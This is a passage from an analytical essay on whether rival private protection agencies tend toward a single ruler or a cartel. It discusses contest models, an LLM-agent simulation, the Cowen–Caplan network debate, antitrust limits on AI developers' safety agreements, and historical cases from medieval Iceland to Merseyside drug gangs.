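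One agent nearly always came to rule in the simulation, but superior force had little to do with it. An agent's chance of winning a fight depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent, and the differences in strength are small. An agent one standard deviation stronger than its opponent wins 55 percent of the time, and an agent four standard deviations stronger wins only 69 percent of the time.

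The submission rule explains this much better. Agents can submit but can't take it back, so the number of agents without a superior can fall but never rise. Among nine independent agents, eight submissions are enough to leave one ruler. As long as agents without a superior sometimes concede to each other, a single ruler will eventually emerge. The rule can also make the effects of luck permanent, because an agent that submits after an unlucky series of losses stays a subordinate even if it is the stronger of the two.

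The prompts also prescribed much of the agents' behaviour. They describe each agent as self-centred and unrestrained by ethics, and suggest that it can get food by robbing in the beginning. They also instruct it to concede only after losing many times to the same robber, so the model did not have to work out a reason to submit. Hunger gave the agents little reason to steal, since an agent with 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on an average day and eats only 1.

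The fall in robbery was also partly built into the simulation. Agents read in their prompt that robbing their own subordinates brings no glory, and the prompt's list of whom they may rob leaves out other agents' subordinates. Once everyone but the ruler is a subordinate, there is hardly anyone left to rob. Subordinates also can't resist a superior, which helps explain why resisted robberies fell from 31.2% of actions to 1.0%.

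*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review of research on such agents, cites the simulation as a sign that they can "spontaneously establish institutions". That overstates the result, because the agents chose when to submit and to whom, but the researchers had already written the institution of permanent, inherited rule into the software. Dai and colleagues more carefully describe their findings as "structurally Hobbesian".

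The choice of language model can also matter a great deal in such simulations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated town called Emergence World, where all ten agents running on Grok were gone within four days, while all ten running on Gemini survived.

### People who could leave

Human participants behaved quite differently when Smith, Skarbek and Wilson tested Nozick's prediction in a laboratory (*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, 2009). They put 72 students in sessions of six. Each student had between 19 and 29 tokens, which could be used to earn money, attack other people's tokens or defend against attack. The chance that an attack succeeded was the attacker's tokens divided by the two sides' combined tokens, which is Hirshleifer's formula with m equal to 1. Students could turn stolen tokens into more attacking force.

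In half of the 12 sessions, the students could also form groups. Group members shared their defences automatically and could lend each other tokens for attacks, and a pooled attack stole more at once. These rules favoured large groups, and Smith and colleagues expected one group to absorb everyone.

That happened peacefully in only one of the six sessions. A well-coordinated group there plundered the others and then invited them in, and by the end every token was being used to earn money. In another session all six students joined the same group, but they kept robbing each other and the group fell apart. Two sessions had two fairly stable groups most of the time. In one of these, members of both groups negotiated a truce over the public chat, and both sides put all their tokens into earning. The truce resembles the one Nozick describes between evenly matched rivals, except that these groups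 set up no court.

In the sessions with groups, an average of 27.7 percent of tokens were earning money at any given time, compared with 35.1 percent in the sessions without them. With so few sessions, that difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that protective associations made these small societies more peaceful.

The sessions lasted 40 minutes, which may be too short for a lead to build up, especially since an attacker had to wait 20 seconds between attacks. But unlike Dai and colleagues' agents, the students could also leave a group whenever they liked, and they often did. Fights in the experiment were more decisive than in the simulation, where they were decided almost by chance, yet the simulation produced one ruler and the experiment usually didn't produce a single lasting group. A theory based only on strength would have got both results wrong. Nozick's clients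 can leave as well, and his prediction depends on their having somewhere better to go.

### What would have to be measured

Predicting whether a small lead will grow requires knowing m. A 10 percent lead hardly matters when m is 0.5 but can be worth nearly everything when m is 0.98, so even a very accurate comparison of two rivals' strength isn't enough, and neither is an estimate of the capability gap between AI developers. Measuring m requires records of both sides' efforts and of who won, and even then the result depends on the formula. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that success may depend on the difference between two efforts instead of their ratio. If so, 1,100 soldiers have a bigger advantage over 1,000 than 11 have over 10. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, treats estimating such formulas as a problem in its own right. One difficulty is that rivals consider their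 chances of winning when they choose how much effort to make. An agency that expects to lose may not fight at all, which leaves no record of how badly it would have lost.

Hirshleifer's formula leaves out distance, which Nozick's second outcome depends on. A side that is 10 percent stronger at home becomes the weaker one wherever distance reduces its force by more than about 9 percent. One side can therefore dominate everyone only if its force weakens little with distance. Otherwise, high decisiveness would help each side dominate its own area, with a sharp border between them.

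The last quantity is the share of its winnings that a side can turn into further force. In the table above, it accounts for the difference between 52 and 99 percent at the same level of decisiveness. Conquered land can feed an army, but it is less clear that new clients strengthen a protective agency. An agency that doubles its clientele has twice the income but also about twice as many people to defend. It becomes stronger in any one dispute only if it can concentrate its forces there, which it can do only while most of its other clients are at peace.

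## How cooperation among rival agencies can become a cartel

Rothbard and Friedman expect protective agencies to arbitrate their clients' disputes because fighting is expensive. The economist Tyler Cowen agrees that agencies could do this. But he thinks agencies that can cooperate to keep the peace may also be able to cooperate against their customers by forming a *cartel*, a group of sellers who agree not to compete with each other.

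Cowen set out the argument in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) and defended it two years later in a rejoinder to Friedman. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help provide it. Stopping an outlaw agency is a public good for the other agencies, and so is a high price that all of them charge. Cowen argues that anarchists are inconsistent because they expect agencies to cooperate against outlaws but not to fix prices.

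### Why cartels usually fail and this one might not

Ordinary cartels have trouble with cheating and with new firms. Barry, Hatfield and colleagues (2023), in *Not from Concentrate*, describe the textbook model of cheating. Suppose that n identical firms charge the price a monopolist would charge and split the profit M, so that each gets M/n a year. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost M for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, keeping the agreement is worth

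M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ)).

A firm has a reason to keep the agreement only if this is at least M, so n can be at most 1/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.75, at most four firms can collude. With 10,000 agencies, the number Friedman guessed, δ would have to be at least 0.9999. Even if the members keep the agreement, the cartel attracts newcomers, who can charge less and take its customers.

Cowen thinks protection differs from most products because it is a *network industry*, in which a firm must cooperate with its rivals to have a product worth selling. He gives it four features. The first is that an agency on bad terms with the others can't win many clients. People will shop at a supermarket that is in a price war with another chain, but they would be reluctant to hire an agency whose verdicts other agencies ignore.

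Agencies with different laws must also agree on how to reach a final decision when their clients clash, so in those cases they all supply the same product. Friedman concedes that agencies could together use force to protect their position in the market, but he considers it unlikely. Cowen thinks the network of agencies is stable only if it can suppress those that reject its arbitrators' rulings, and it could do the same to an agency that breaks an agreement on prices.

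Under these conditions, a newcomer could offer equally good guards and judges at half the price and still fail. If the established agencies refuse to arbitrate with it, its clients have to settle every dispute with the other agencies' clients by force. If a member cuts its prices, the others can expel it and refuse to arbitrate with it too. Cowen thinks the members could then divide the land into exclusive territories and tax the people living there.

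### Whether many small agencies could collude

Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). As Cowen reports the argument, Friedman thinks the other agencies would not need to threaten an outlaw agency, because it would have to settle its disputes by violence and would lose its customers as a result. Friedman also expects there to be too many agencies for collusion to work, and he considers businessmen less hungry for power than government officials.

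Cowen doubts that the market alone would ruin an outlaw agency, because it could attract guilty clients by promising never to hand them over for trial. He thinks the other agencies would make it fail by threatening it or cutting it off, and they could do the same to an honest competitor. He also doesn't think businessmen differ in temperament from officials. The owners of a private network could keep the profits of a coup, which might make a coup more likely.

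Having many agencies does not reassure Cowen either. He says the many existing police forces and local governments collude anyway. He cares about how many independent bodies can make a final decision. If small agencies stayed independent of a national network, he would expect them to form local cartels, more like the Swiss confederacy than a united Europe, and some of these cartels to merge over time.

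Small agencies would also depend more on their rivals. If each person is equally likely to have a dispute with anyone else, an agency with half the population has to deal with other agencies in half of its clients' disputes, while an agency with one ten-thousandth of the population has to do so in 99.99 percent. Barry and colleagues make the same point about estate agents. A rival represents the other side in almost all of a small agent's sales, so she has to stay on good terms with the other agents.

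They argue that having more and smaller firms can therefore encourage collusion in such industries. One of their examples is the NASDAQ stock exchange, where more than 50 dealers traded Apple's shares and new ones could easily enter. The US Department of Justice nevertheless found that NASDAQ dealers had colluded on prices for years. Small dealers relied heavily on other dealers, and the industry adopted rules that used this dependence to stop them from undercutting their rivals.

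Barry and colleagues also mention mid-sized American share offerings. Between 2001 and 2016, underwriters charged a fee of exactly 7 percent in more than 96 percent of them. They do not claim to have shown that dependence on rivals caused this. But the NASDAQ case shows that having many sellers does not by itself prevent collusion.

### Agreements between pairs of agencies

The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that agencies would need a central network. In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993), he points out that most crime is local. Los Angeles might have 20 agencies, which would often deal with each other but rarely with an agency in Boston. Each could make a separate contract with each of the other 19, so there would be no central body to expel an agency that charged less.

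Caplan also distinguishes boycotts that protect the people who join them from boycotts that mostly benefit others. People avoid thieves because dealing with them is dangerous. An agency that refuses to deal with an honest competitor that charges less gives up a profitable arrangement, and most of the benefit goes to its other rivals. Caplan calls this second kind of boycott altruistic and thinks it would need coercion or a strong ideology. If he is right, agencies could shut out outlaws without being able to enforce a price, and anarchists would not be contradicting themselves by saying so.

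Some networks can enforce even an altruistic boycott. A bank could not easily launch a credit card alone, because it would have to persuade millions of shops to accept it. Expulsion from Visa is therefore a serious threat, whereas an economist who leaves the American Economic Association loses much less.

Caplan expects protection to be closer to the economists' association. Cases differ too much for a central system to save much money, and agencies would inherit many of their common rules from custom. They would also earn money by patrolling streets, guarding buildings and walking people home, which they could keep doing after a quarrel with the network.

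This last point is weaker than it looks, because even ordinary guarding sometimes depends on good relations with rivals. A guard who catches a burglar needs the burglar's agency to accept the arrest. It also doesn't help much that the networks would be local, since Nozick predicted one dominant agency in each territory. A cartel of all 20 agencies in Los Angeles would fit that prediction.

### Which agreements enforce themselves

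*Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) develops the distinction between the two boycotts into a general answer to Cowen. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party gains by keeping it as long as the others do. Common standards are usually self-enforcing, but price-fixing isn't.

An invented example shows the difference. Agencies A and B each choose whether to follow common court rules or their own. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

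| | B follows common rules | B follows its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows common rules** | 5, 5 | 1, 2 |
| **A follows its own rules** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B follows the common rules, A gets 5 by following them too and only 2 by refusing, so nobody has to punish A to keep it in the agreement. Getting started may be harder, because neither agency wants to adopt the rules alone.

Now suppose that the same agencies agree to charge a high price.

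| | B charges the agreed price | B undercuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the agreed price** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A undercuts it** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both agencies undercut and end up with 3, and their customers pay less.

Cowen fears that agencies would tie the two agreements together. Suppose an agency that undercuts the others also loses access to the common courts. In the example, going without common rules reduces A's payoff by 3, so undercutting now brings A only 4, less than the 5 it gets by charging the agreed price. Price-fixing is then self-enforcing, provided the others actually shut A out.

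With only two agencies, B would lose as much as A by shutting A out. With 20 equal agencies, A would still lose the full 3, but each of the others would lose only about 0.16, because A is just one of its 19 arbitration partners. So each participant loses less from a boycott as the number of agencies grows. As Caplan points out, though, each would still do slightly better by dealing with A and leaving the boycott to the others. To sustain the boycott, the agencies would also have to punish those that deal with A or reward those that refuse. Barry and colleagues say that collusion in collaborative industries can work this way, with firms refusing to deal with price-cutters and rewarding others that refuse.

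Cowen thought the history of failed cartels was weak evidence about collusion in network industries, because most of those cartels did not control a network their members needed. In a 2007 reprint of their article, Caplan and Stringham replied that collusion seems no more common or successful in network industries than elsewhere. As a modern example, they cited the credit card networks Visa and MasterCard, which each had thousands of member firms that shared a payment system but competed vigorously for customers.

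As Caplan admitted in 1993, American antitrust law could explain why Visa did not set one interest rate for all its banks. It might have ended up in court if it had tried. Evidence from before antitrust law is therefore more useful. In that period, American banks settled payments with each other through clearinghouses, which could inspect a member's accounts, fine it or expel it. Expulsion was a serious punishment because it signaled to the public that the bank might be unsound.

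Even so, members could leave. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a clearing system in New England that some members found too restrictive and high-handed. Many of them moved to a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, when it opened in 1858. These cases show that a network able to punish its members may still lose them to a competitor. The cases can't settle how often collusion succeeds, since Caplan and Stringham say that fully comparing network industries with others was beyond the scope of their article.

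But the Suffolk Bank could not send armed men after banks that left. Neither can Visa, which limits that comparison too. Caplan and Stringham, in *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes*, describe a Visa committee that judges disputes between member banks under Visa's rules, quickly and without lawyers. A bank that left Visa could still take its disputes to the public courts, while an agency outside the only arbitration network in a stateless city would have to improvise a deal or fight.

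### Keeping newcomers out

Cowen and the economist Daniel Sutter had by then extended the argument beyond protection. In a 1999 article, they argued that any society able to enforce good cooperation through shared norms would also be prone to some kinds of cartel. They call this the paradox of cooperation. In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (2005), they accept Caplan and Stringham's point that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but deny that arbitration is as simple as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

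In their example, a client of an agency called Able accuses a client of another agency, Baker. Each agency can stand firm or back down. Each would most like the other to back down, but would rather back down itself than fight. The two stable outcomes are those in which only one agency backs down. Both are peaceful, but nothing in the game favours the agency whose client is in the right. If the same agency keeps backing down, it will lose its clients, as in Nozick's account.

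An arbitrator can help by telling the agencies, based on the evidence, which of them should back down. The agencies first have to decide who belongs to the arrangement, who may serve as an arbitrator, which rules apply and how to deal with members that ignore a ruling. They have to make these decisions repeatedly, as new agencies appear and arbitrators retire. Cowen and Sutter argue that a group organised enough to do this could also refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer, which they call Young Guns.

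Cowen and Sutter give several reasons why Able might not make its own deal with Young Guns, even to avoid a fight. The network could expel Able for making a deal, or help it if the dispute became violent. It could also stop employing any arbitrator who heard a case involving Young Guns. The network could watch its arbitrators quite easily, whereas cheating on a price is often hard to detect. If Able backed down, its clients might move to a member willing to stand firm.

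That last reason depends on clients seeing a settlement as weakness. They would dislike an agency that abandoned good claims, but they might be happy with one that sent their claims to a fair judge and avoided a fight. In that case, Able would gain by breaking the boycott. The threat to arbitrators is more convincing, at least where they get nearly all their work from the network.

The network could also take the milder step of letting Young Guns use its arbitrators but instructing them to favour members. The arbitrators would give Young Guns just enough to make fighting unattractive. Clients would find this bias harder to see than a boycott. Members could also use their power on each other. For example, if two-thirds of them could vote to expel an agency, they could threaten to expel one that let its clients use drugs unless it adopted the same ban as theirs.

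Cowen and Sutter concede that the network might fail to fix prices, at least at first. Price cuts can be hard to observe, expelling members is costly, and several agencies might leave together. They suggest that this problem would disappear if a core group of agencies began to levy taxes, since people would then have to pay those agencies no matter what a competitor offered. They admit this part is more speculative. It also requires the agencies to use force against their own customers, which is a much bigger step than refusing to arbitrate.

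The two historical examples better support the claim about newcomers. Medieval merchants needed a guild to protect them from princes who seized their goods. A boycott of an offending city tended to collapse because the fewer merchants went there, the more the city would offer those who did. Guilds could prevent this by threatening to expel anyone who broke the boycott. Once they had that power, they often used it to restrict entry to the trade.

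The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, began in the early 1900s with rules to make football less violent. In 1952, it approved measures to punish colleges that paid their players. Cowen and Sutter describe the limit on players' pay as a cartel, and note that a rival association had not broken it. Unlike Caplan and Stringham's bankers, the colleges apparently did not find it worthwhile to switch to the rival. Both examples fit the idea that an organisation with a useful power to punish may later use it to restrict competition, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

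### Private law under antitrust rules

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000). He agrees with Friedman that outlaw agencies would probably lose customers without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that there is room for optimism about network effects. But he thinks successful collusion could do enormous harm, while the benefits of fully private law are not obviously large. Even a small chance of collusion is therefore enough to put most people off fully private law.

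He points out that debates about private schools or medicine assume that somebody keeps the peace, and he would assume the same for law. People would choose among private laws, courts and police, and a central government would stop the suppliers from colluding. That government would also defend the country against invasion, since an army that can resist invaders can also resist a league of agencies.

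To enforce antitrust rules, this government would have to be stronger than any likely combination of agencies and decide when they may jointly use force. That is close to Nozick's first mark of a state, so Hanson avoids a private cartel by accepting a public monopoly on the final decision about such uses of force. His government would be smaller than a minimal state in one respect, because it would leave protection against ordinary crime to the market.

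The rules could be hard to apply. A regulator would want to let agencies boycott a firm that ignores fair rulings, but not one that merely charges less. The agencies would have an incentive to describe a cheap competitor as unreliable. Barry and colleagues suggest that an investigator could look for evidence such as agencies repeatedly refusing to deal with firms soon after those firms cut their prices.

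Something also has to restrain the government, and Hanson relies on public opinion. He thinks it sets rough limits on every government and broader limits on democratic ones. If people regarded defence and antitrust as a government's only legitimate functions, it would probably not visibly take on others. He accepts that people might come to want more from government, but says fully private law would then be no safer, because agencies could also turn into governments if enough of their customers wanted it.

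### Agreements among AI developers

Unlike a protective agency, a frontier developer can sell its product even if its rivals refuse to deal with it. By Caplan's standards, frontier developers are therefore at most a weak network. That makes it harder for them to punish a company for cutting its prices, but also for abandoning a safety agreement.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such agreements are needed because competition could push developers to neglect safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Few details of how the agreement worked were public. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models.

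An agreement between two companies to test each other's models can be self-enforcing, because each learns something about its own models and can stop if the other does. An agreement to share information about threats is less stable, because a company might use what others report while hiding its own embarrassing incidents. It holds best if members lose access when they stop contributing. Common safety tests make models easier to compare, but a company whose model does badly on them has a reason to leave.

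A joint slowdown could resemble either of the two payoff tables. If each developer would rather pause as long as all the others do, the agreement resembles the one on common court rules, and developers would mainly need a reliable way to check that the others had paused. If a developer would gain by continuing while everyone else waits, the agreement resembles price-fixing, and the members would need both a way to check and the ability to impose a loss larger than the gain from continuing.

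American antitrust law limits which of these agreements developers can make. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good in the particular case. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

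Developers therefore could not safely agree on a minimum price, even to fund safety research. Nor could two of them safely agree that one would sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers. Felstead sees less danger in joint testing or sharing incident reports, and thinks courts would probably uphold most such work. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans during this work would be riskier, because it could help companies compete less.

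A joint pause is the hardest case because it limits output. Felstead assesses four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Each begins when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Form of pause | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | The contract | Considerable, because a court could find it illegal *per se* |
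| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when any model fails | The contracts with the auditor | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests make the rule of reason more likely |
| The law requires a pause | The government | None for obeying the law |

Developers therefore face the least legal risk from private arrangements that give them the least power to hold each other to a pause. A contract gives them more formal power, but a court would not enforce a contract it found illegal.

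The courts recognise something like Cowen's network industry. In a case about the NCAA, the Supreme Court said that some industries need agreements between competitors for their product to exist. College teams have no match to sell unless they agree on the size of the field and how much violence to allow. AI developers can't easily make this argument, since each can release a model without the others.

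Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter even lawful cooperation. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. Anthropic had asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what kinds of safety coordination were allowed. New guidelines would reduce the uncertainty, but private parties could still sue.

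A 1993 act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, but it does not cover limits on output. So Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, but regulators could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

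That last power matters because of Cowen's dilemma. Suppose the leading developers pooled computing power for safety tests and refused to share it with any company that skipped them. If the threat of losing access were enough to make a careless company change its behaviour, it could also keep out a careful company that charged less. The members could also write tests that only they could afford to run. A government that can inspect the tests and overrule the members gives some protection against this, much as in Hanson's proposal. Developers in different countries have no common government to do that, or to require all of them to pause.

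## What happened in historical markets for private protection

People in many places have bought protection from private sellers, sometimes with no government above the sellers, but more often under one too weak or distant to protect the buyers. These markets show what sellers did when they could lose more in a fight than laboratory tokens. In each case, it matters how many protectors there were at the start and at the end, what changed the number, whether clients could switch protectors, and whether there was an outside state.

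### Iceland's chieftains

Medieval Iceland probably came closer than any other well-documented society to the market that Rothbard and Friedman describe. Settlers arrived from about 870, founded a national assembly around 930, and had no king until 1262. *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson 2016) describes a country with laws and courts but no executive. At the assembly, an official recited a third of the laws each year, and each quarter of the country had a court. Nobody was employed to carry out verdicts, so the winner of a case had to enforce the verdict or find someone who could.

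Farmers usually turned to a chieftain. There were about 40 chieftaincies, and each gave its owner the right to appoint judges and vote on laws. An owner could sell a chieftaincy, give it away or leave it to an heir. Every farmer had to declare which chieftain he followed, but he could switch at a set time, in front of witnesses. A chieftain who lost too many followers might have to sell his chieftaincy.

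Friedman brought this system to economists' attention in 1979. He saw it as evidence that competing enforcers could share one body of law for more than three centuries. He also estimated that even in its last and most violent decades, the rate of killing was roughly equal to the US murder rate in the 1970s.

Gogłoza (2018) argues in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* that such readings exaggerate how many people could choose their chieftain. Early in the 12th century, Iceland had about 4,560 farmers with full rights in a population of around 60,000. Labourers and servants had to belong to a household and counted as followers of the chieftain its head followed. A farmer also needed special permission to follow a chieftain from another quarter of the country.

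Tenants had a strong reason to stay with a chieftain who was also their landlord. Historians disagree about how common this was. Orri Vésteinsson counts 2,500 leased farms in the 12th century and thinks the tenants had almost no political freedom, while Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks there were far fewer tenants and that they were fairly independent.

A market can work even if only heads of households choose, since families today often buy insurance that way. But Gogłoza writes that chieftains cared most about the richest tenth of farmers. Competition could therefore have made them attentive to wealthy followers without doing much for anyone else.

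### How the chieftaincies came under five families

By 1220, a few families controlled most of Iceland. Early on, a chief might have had 10 to 20 armed men. By the 13th century, five families with forces of 700 to 800 controlled the whole island, according to *Not becoming a state* (Hall, 2018).

On Nozick's account, we would expect farmers to have left weak chieftains for strong ones. Some surely did, but ambitious men also acquired multiple chieftaincies, often through marriages and alliances. In 1190, for example, Gudmund Thorvaldsson gained control of two chieftaincies in the north and used them to abolish the local spring assembly, saying he wanted to avoid conflict there. From then on, a single lord ruled the district. Farmers there still had the right to change chieftain, but there was no other chieftain nearby to choose.

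Clients' freedom to leave an agency does little to keep the market competitive if agencies can buy or inherit each other. This problem for Rothbard and Friedman is separate from war and price-fixing.

In *Institutional evolution in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, Solvason (1993) attributes the decline to rent-seeking, which means using a privileged position to collect income without producing more in return. On this account, the turning point was the tithe, a church tax that the assembly introduced in 1096 or 1097 and Iceland's first real tax. Many chieftains also controlled churches, so they gained an income that farmers could not withhold by following another chieftain. Chieftains became local monopolists and then competed for territory.

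Jakobsson also begins with the tithe, but gives more weight to the Church as an example of authority over a territory, and to a later reform. In 1143, almost half of the chieftains were also priests. In 1190, the archbishop in Norway forbade priests to hold secular offices. Some leading families in the west chose careers in the Church, which helped the Sturlungs, soon the most powerful family in Iceland, take over the region. The reform fits the timing better, since most of the regional lordships appeared almost a century after the tithe. But the tithe may still have made chieftaincies more worth collecting.

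From 1235 the families fought each other viciously, and the Sturlungs also fought among themselves. Jakobsson suggests that the new lordships were unstable because neither law nor tradition supported them. A lord often ruled on behalf of other chieftains, who still legally owned their chieftaincies. The lords also made farmers pay tolls in sheep and cheese.

By 1246, Thord Sighvatsson controlled northern Iceland and Gizur Thorvaldsson opposed him from the south. Both had sworn loyalty to the king of Norway, so they sailed to Norway and asked him to settle their dispute. This resembles Nozick's outcome in which evenly matched agencies agree to obey a third judge, but the king also wanted to rule Iceland himself. By 1250, no lord could rule there without his support. The Icelanders accepted him as their ruler, region by region, between 1262 and 1264.

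The families already held most of Iceland before the king of Norway had much influence there, so his interference can't explain why so few people had come to hold so many chieftaincies. An anarchist could still blame Norway for the collapse, since the king did encourage the rivals and one of the Sturlungs had offered to conquer Iceland for him.

Hall asks instead why Iceland did not form a state earlier, as theories of state formation would predict. Hall hypothesizes that feuds, and the customs for settling them, kept the peace well enough that people did not need a ruler, and also prevented anyone from gathering too much power. If this is right, feuding, which Nozick considers a serious defect of the state of nature, helped keep Iceland's protectors small for about 200 years.

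### Protection where the state was weak

Sicily had a government in the 19th century but few police. *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Pavlov and Sardell, 2021) describes how reforms between 1812 and 1863 ended feudalism and raised the number of landowners from 2,000 to 20,000. The old nobles had guarded their estates with private armies. Most of the new owners could not do this, and the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, many of them former criminals. Some peasants who had lost the use of common and church land turned to robbery.

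The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in 1993 that the mafia was an industry that sold the missing protection. The economist Oriana Bandiera's model, which Pavlov and Sardell summarise, helps explain why so many landowners bought it. A thief who finds one farm guarded can rob the farm next door. Suppose thieves rob two of ten farms each year. If five owners hire guards, both robberies fall on the other five, whose risk rises from 20 to 40 percent. Each new customer increases the danger to owners without protection, until everyone pays.

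This resembles Nozick's spiral, but it drives people to buy protection, not necessarily from the strongest seller. Customers can also spend a lot on protection that mostly shifts thefts to other victims and prevents few of them. And since thieves make the service valuable, the seller has a reason not to get rid of them all. The anthropologist Anton Blok found that the mafia occasionally let bandits operate in return for a share of their profits, and that it even helped them steal cattle.

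The mafia was most active where there was something worth stealing. Lemon farms were about 30 times as profitable as grape or olive farms, and harder to guard. Sulphur mines attracted the mafia too. Poorer areas could have many bandits but little organised protection, because landowners lost too little to justify paying for it.

Pavlov and Sardell built a simulation in which the police and the mafia both prevent thefts. If the police stop a share s of attempted thefts and the mafia stops a share g of the rest, then (1 − s)(1 − g) of them succeed. A mafia that stops half of the thefts the police miss lowers the success rate from 100 to 50 percent when there are no police, but only from 10 to 5 percent when the police already stop 90 percent. Better policing should therefore reduce what people will pay for private protection. But the model leaves out violence, so it can't show what happens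 to a customer who wants to stop paying.

Gambetta describes the Sicilian mafia as separate "families", each with its own territory. They did not merge into a single company that ruled Sicily, but an unhappy customer still usually had no other family to turn to. Nozick predicted that rivals might divide territory this way, but the families behaved more like Konrad and Skaperdas's lords than like Nozick's agencies.

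Russian businesses faced a similar lack of protection in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The sociologist Federico Varese linked the rise of the Russian mafia to the weakness of the legal institutions that the new market economy needed. Small businesses told the researchers Timothy Frye and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya that they saw the mafia as a substitute for police and courts.

Another sociologist, Vadim Volkov, described a market in which gangs, former security officers and serving policemen sold protection. A business called its protector its "roof". When two businesses had a dispute, their roofs often met to negotiate, much as Friedman expects agencies to do. But the roofs could also fight, and many extorted money from the businesses they protected.

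A 1992 Russian law allowed private security firms to register, and thousands did. Some businesses took the risk of replacing a gang with one of these firms. Successful gang leaders bought shares in legal companies, which gave them property that courts could protect. Around 2000, the state recovered and took back much of the control it had lost. Many security firms remained, but they now worked under a single authority, the state, which none of them had created.

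### When armed groups settle down to tax

The economist Mancur Olson distinguished a *roving bandit*, who robs people and moves on, from a *stationary bandit*, who stays, taxes them regularly and keeps other bandits away. According to *State-Building in Historical Perspective* (Boix 2010), in models of this choice, the bandit's decision depends on how steady the income is and how much he values the future.

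Suppose a village produces goods worth $100 a year. A bandit can take everything once, after which the villagers leave, or tax them $30 every year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the taxes are worth 30/(1 − 0.9), or $300, so the bandit earns more by staying. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of driving the bandit out each year, the taxes are worth 30/(1 − 0.45), or about $55, and the bandit earns more by plundering. A protector that feels secure therefore has more reason to look after the people it taxes, although they are also less likely to get rid of it.

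In 2010, Boix noted that such models had little evidence behind them. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra provided some in a 2020 study of eastern Congo. He reconstructed the history of armed groups at mining sites and in villages, and compared what the groups did before and after changes in the world prices of two minerals.

Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, protected them and taxed the output. Gold is easy to hide, so it is difficult to tax at the mine. When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. They taxed people there, sold mining permits and set up administrations.

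Both minerals became more valuable, so value alone can't explain where the groups settled. The groups also needed something they could observe and tax. Sánchez de la Sierra found that people were better off with a stationary bandit from a militia or the Congolese army, but that doesn't mean they chose it. A miner could try to hide gold or move away, but could not hire a different group to guard the same mine.

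In eastern Congo, higher prices led armed groups to settle, which complicates Boix's prediction from the models that sudden price shocks should destroy the rule of stationary bandits and bring back conflict. A price rise gives armed groups more reason to attack a place but also more reason to govern it, so the effect probably depends on whether the group in control can hold off its rivals.

### Gangs inside working states

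Medellín, in Colombia, has several hundred street gangs, many of which settle disputes, punish thieves and collect payments from residents and shops. Most are tied to a much smaller number of larger criminal organisations, which help limit wars between the gangs. Each gang has a local monopoly, so residents can't choose a different one without moving to another neighbourhood. The number of gangs in the city has nevertheless remained large.

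Gangs do not always govern less where the state is stronger. Christopher Blattman and his co-authors studied a 1987 change to Medellín's internal boundaries that left some blocks closer to the state's security services than similar blocks nearby. Over the next three decades, gangs governed more in the closer blocks than in the similar ones.

Gang leaders explained that they earned money from selling drugs, and that an orderly, loyal neighbourhood gave the police fewer reasons to come in. The result is the opposite of what the Sicilian simulation would suggest. Better policing makes protection less valuable when it is a gang's main product, but can make it more useful to a gang that provides it to shelter another business.

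Police and gangs also coexist in Merseyside, the English county that includes Liverpool. *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets* (Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2025) studied 134 organised crime groups there, using police records of more than 100,000 incidents between 2015 and 2018. These groups mainly want territory in which to sell drugs, so they are not protective agencies. But no court will defend a drug dealer's claim to a street, so the groups have to settle such claims themselves.

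Campana and colleagues divided the county into 180 areas and used the number of drug-dealing crimes in each to estimate how much money could be made there. They measured control by counting the days during which every crime linked to an organised group in an area was linked to the same group. Control lasted longest and violence was low in areas with middling revenue. The most profitable areas had more groups, more violence and shorter periods of control.

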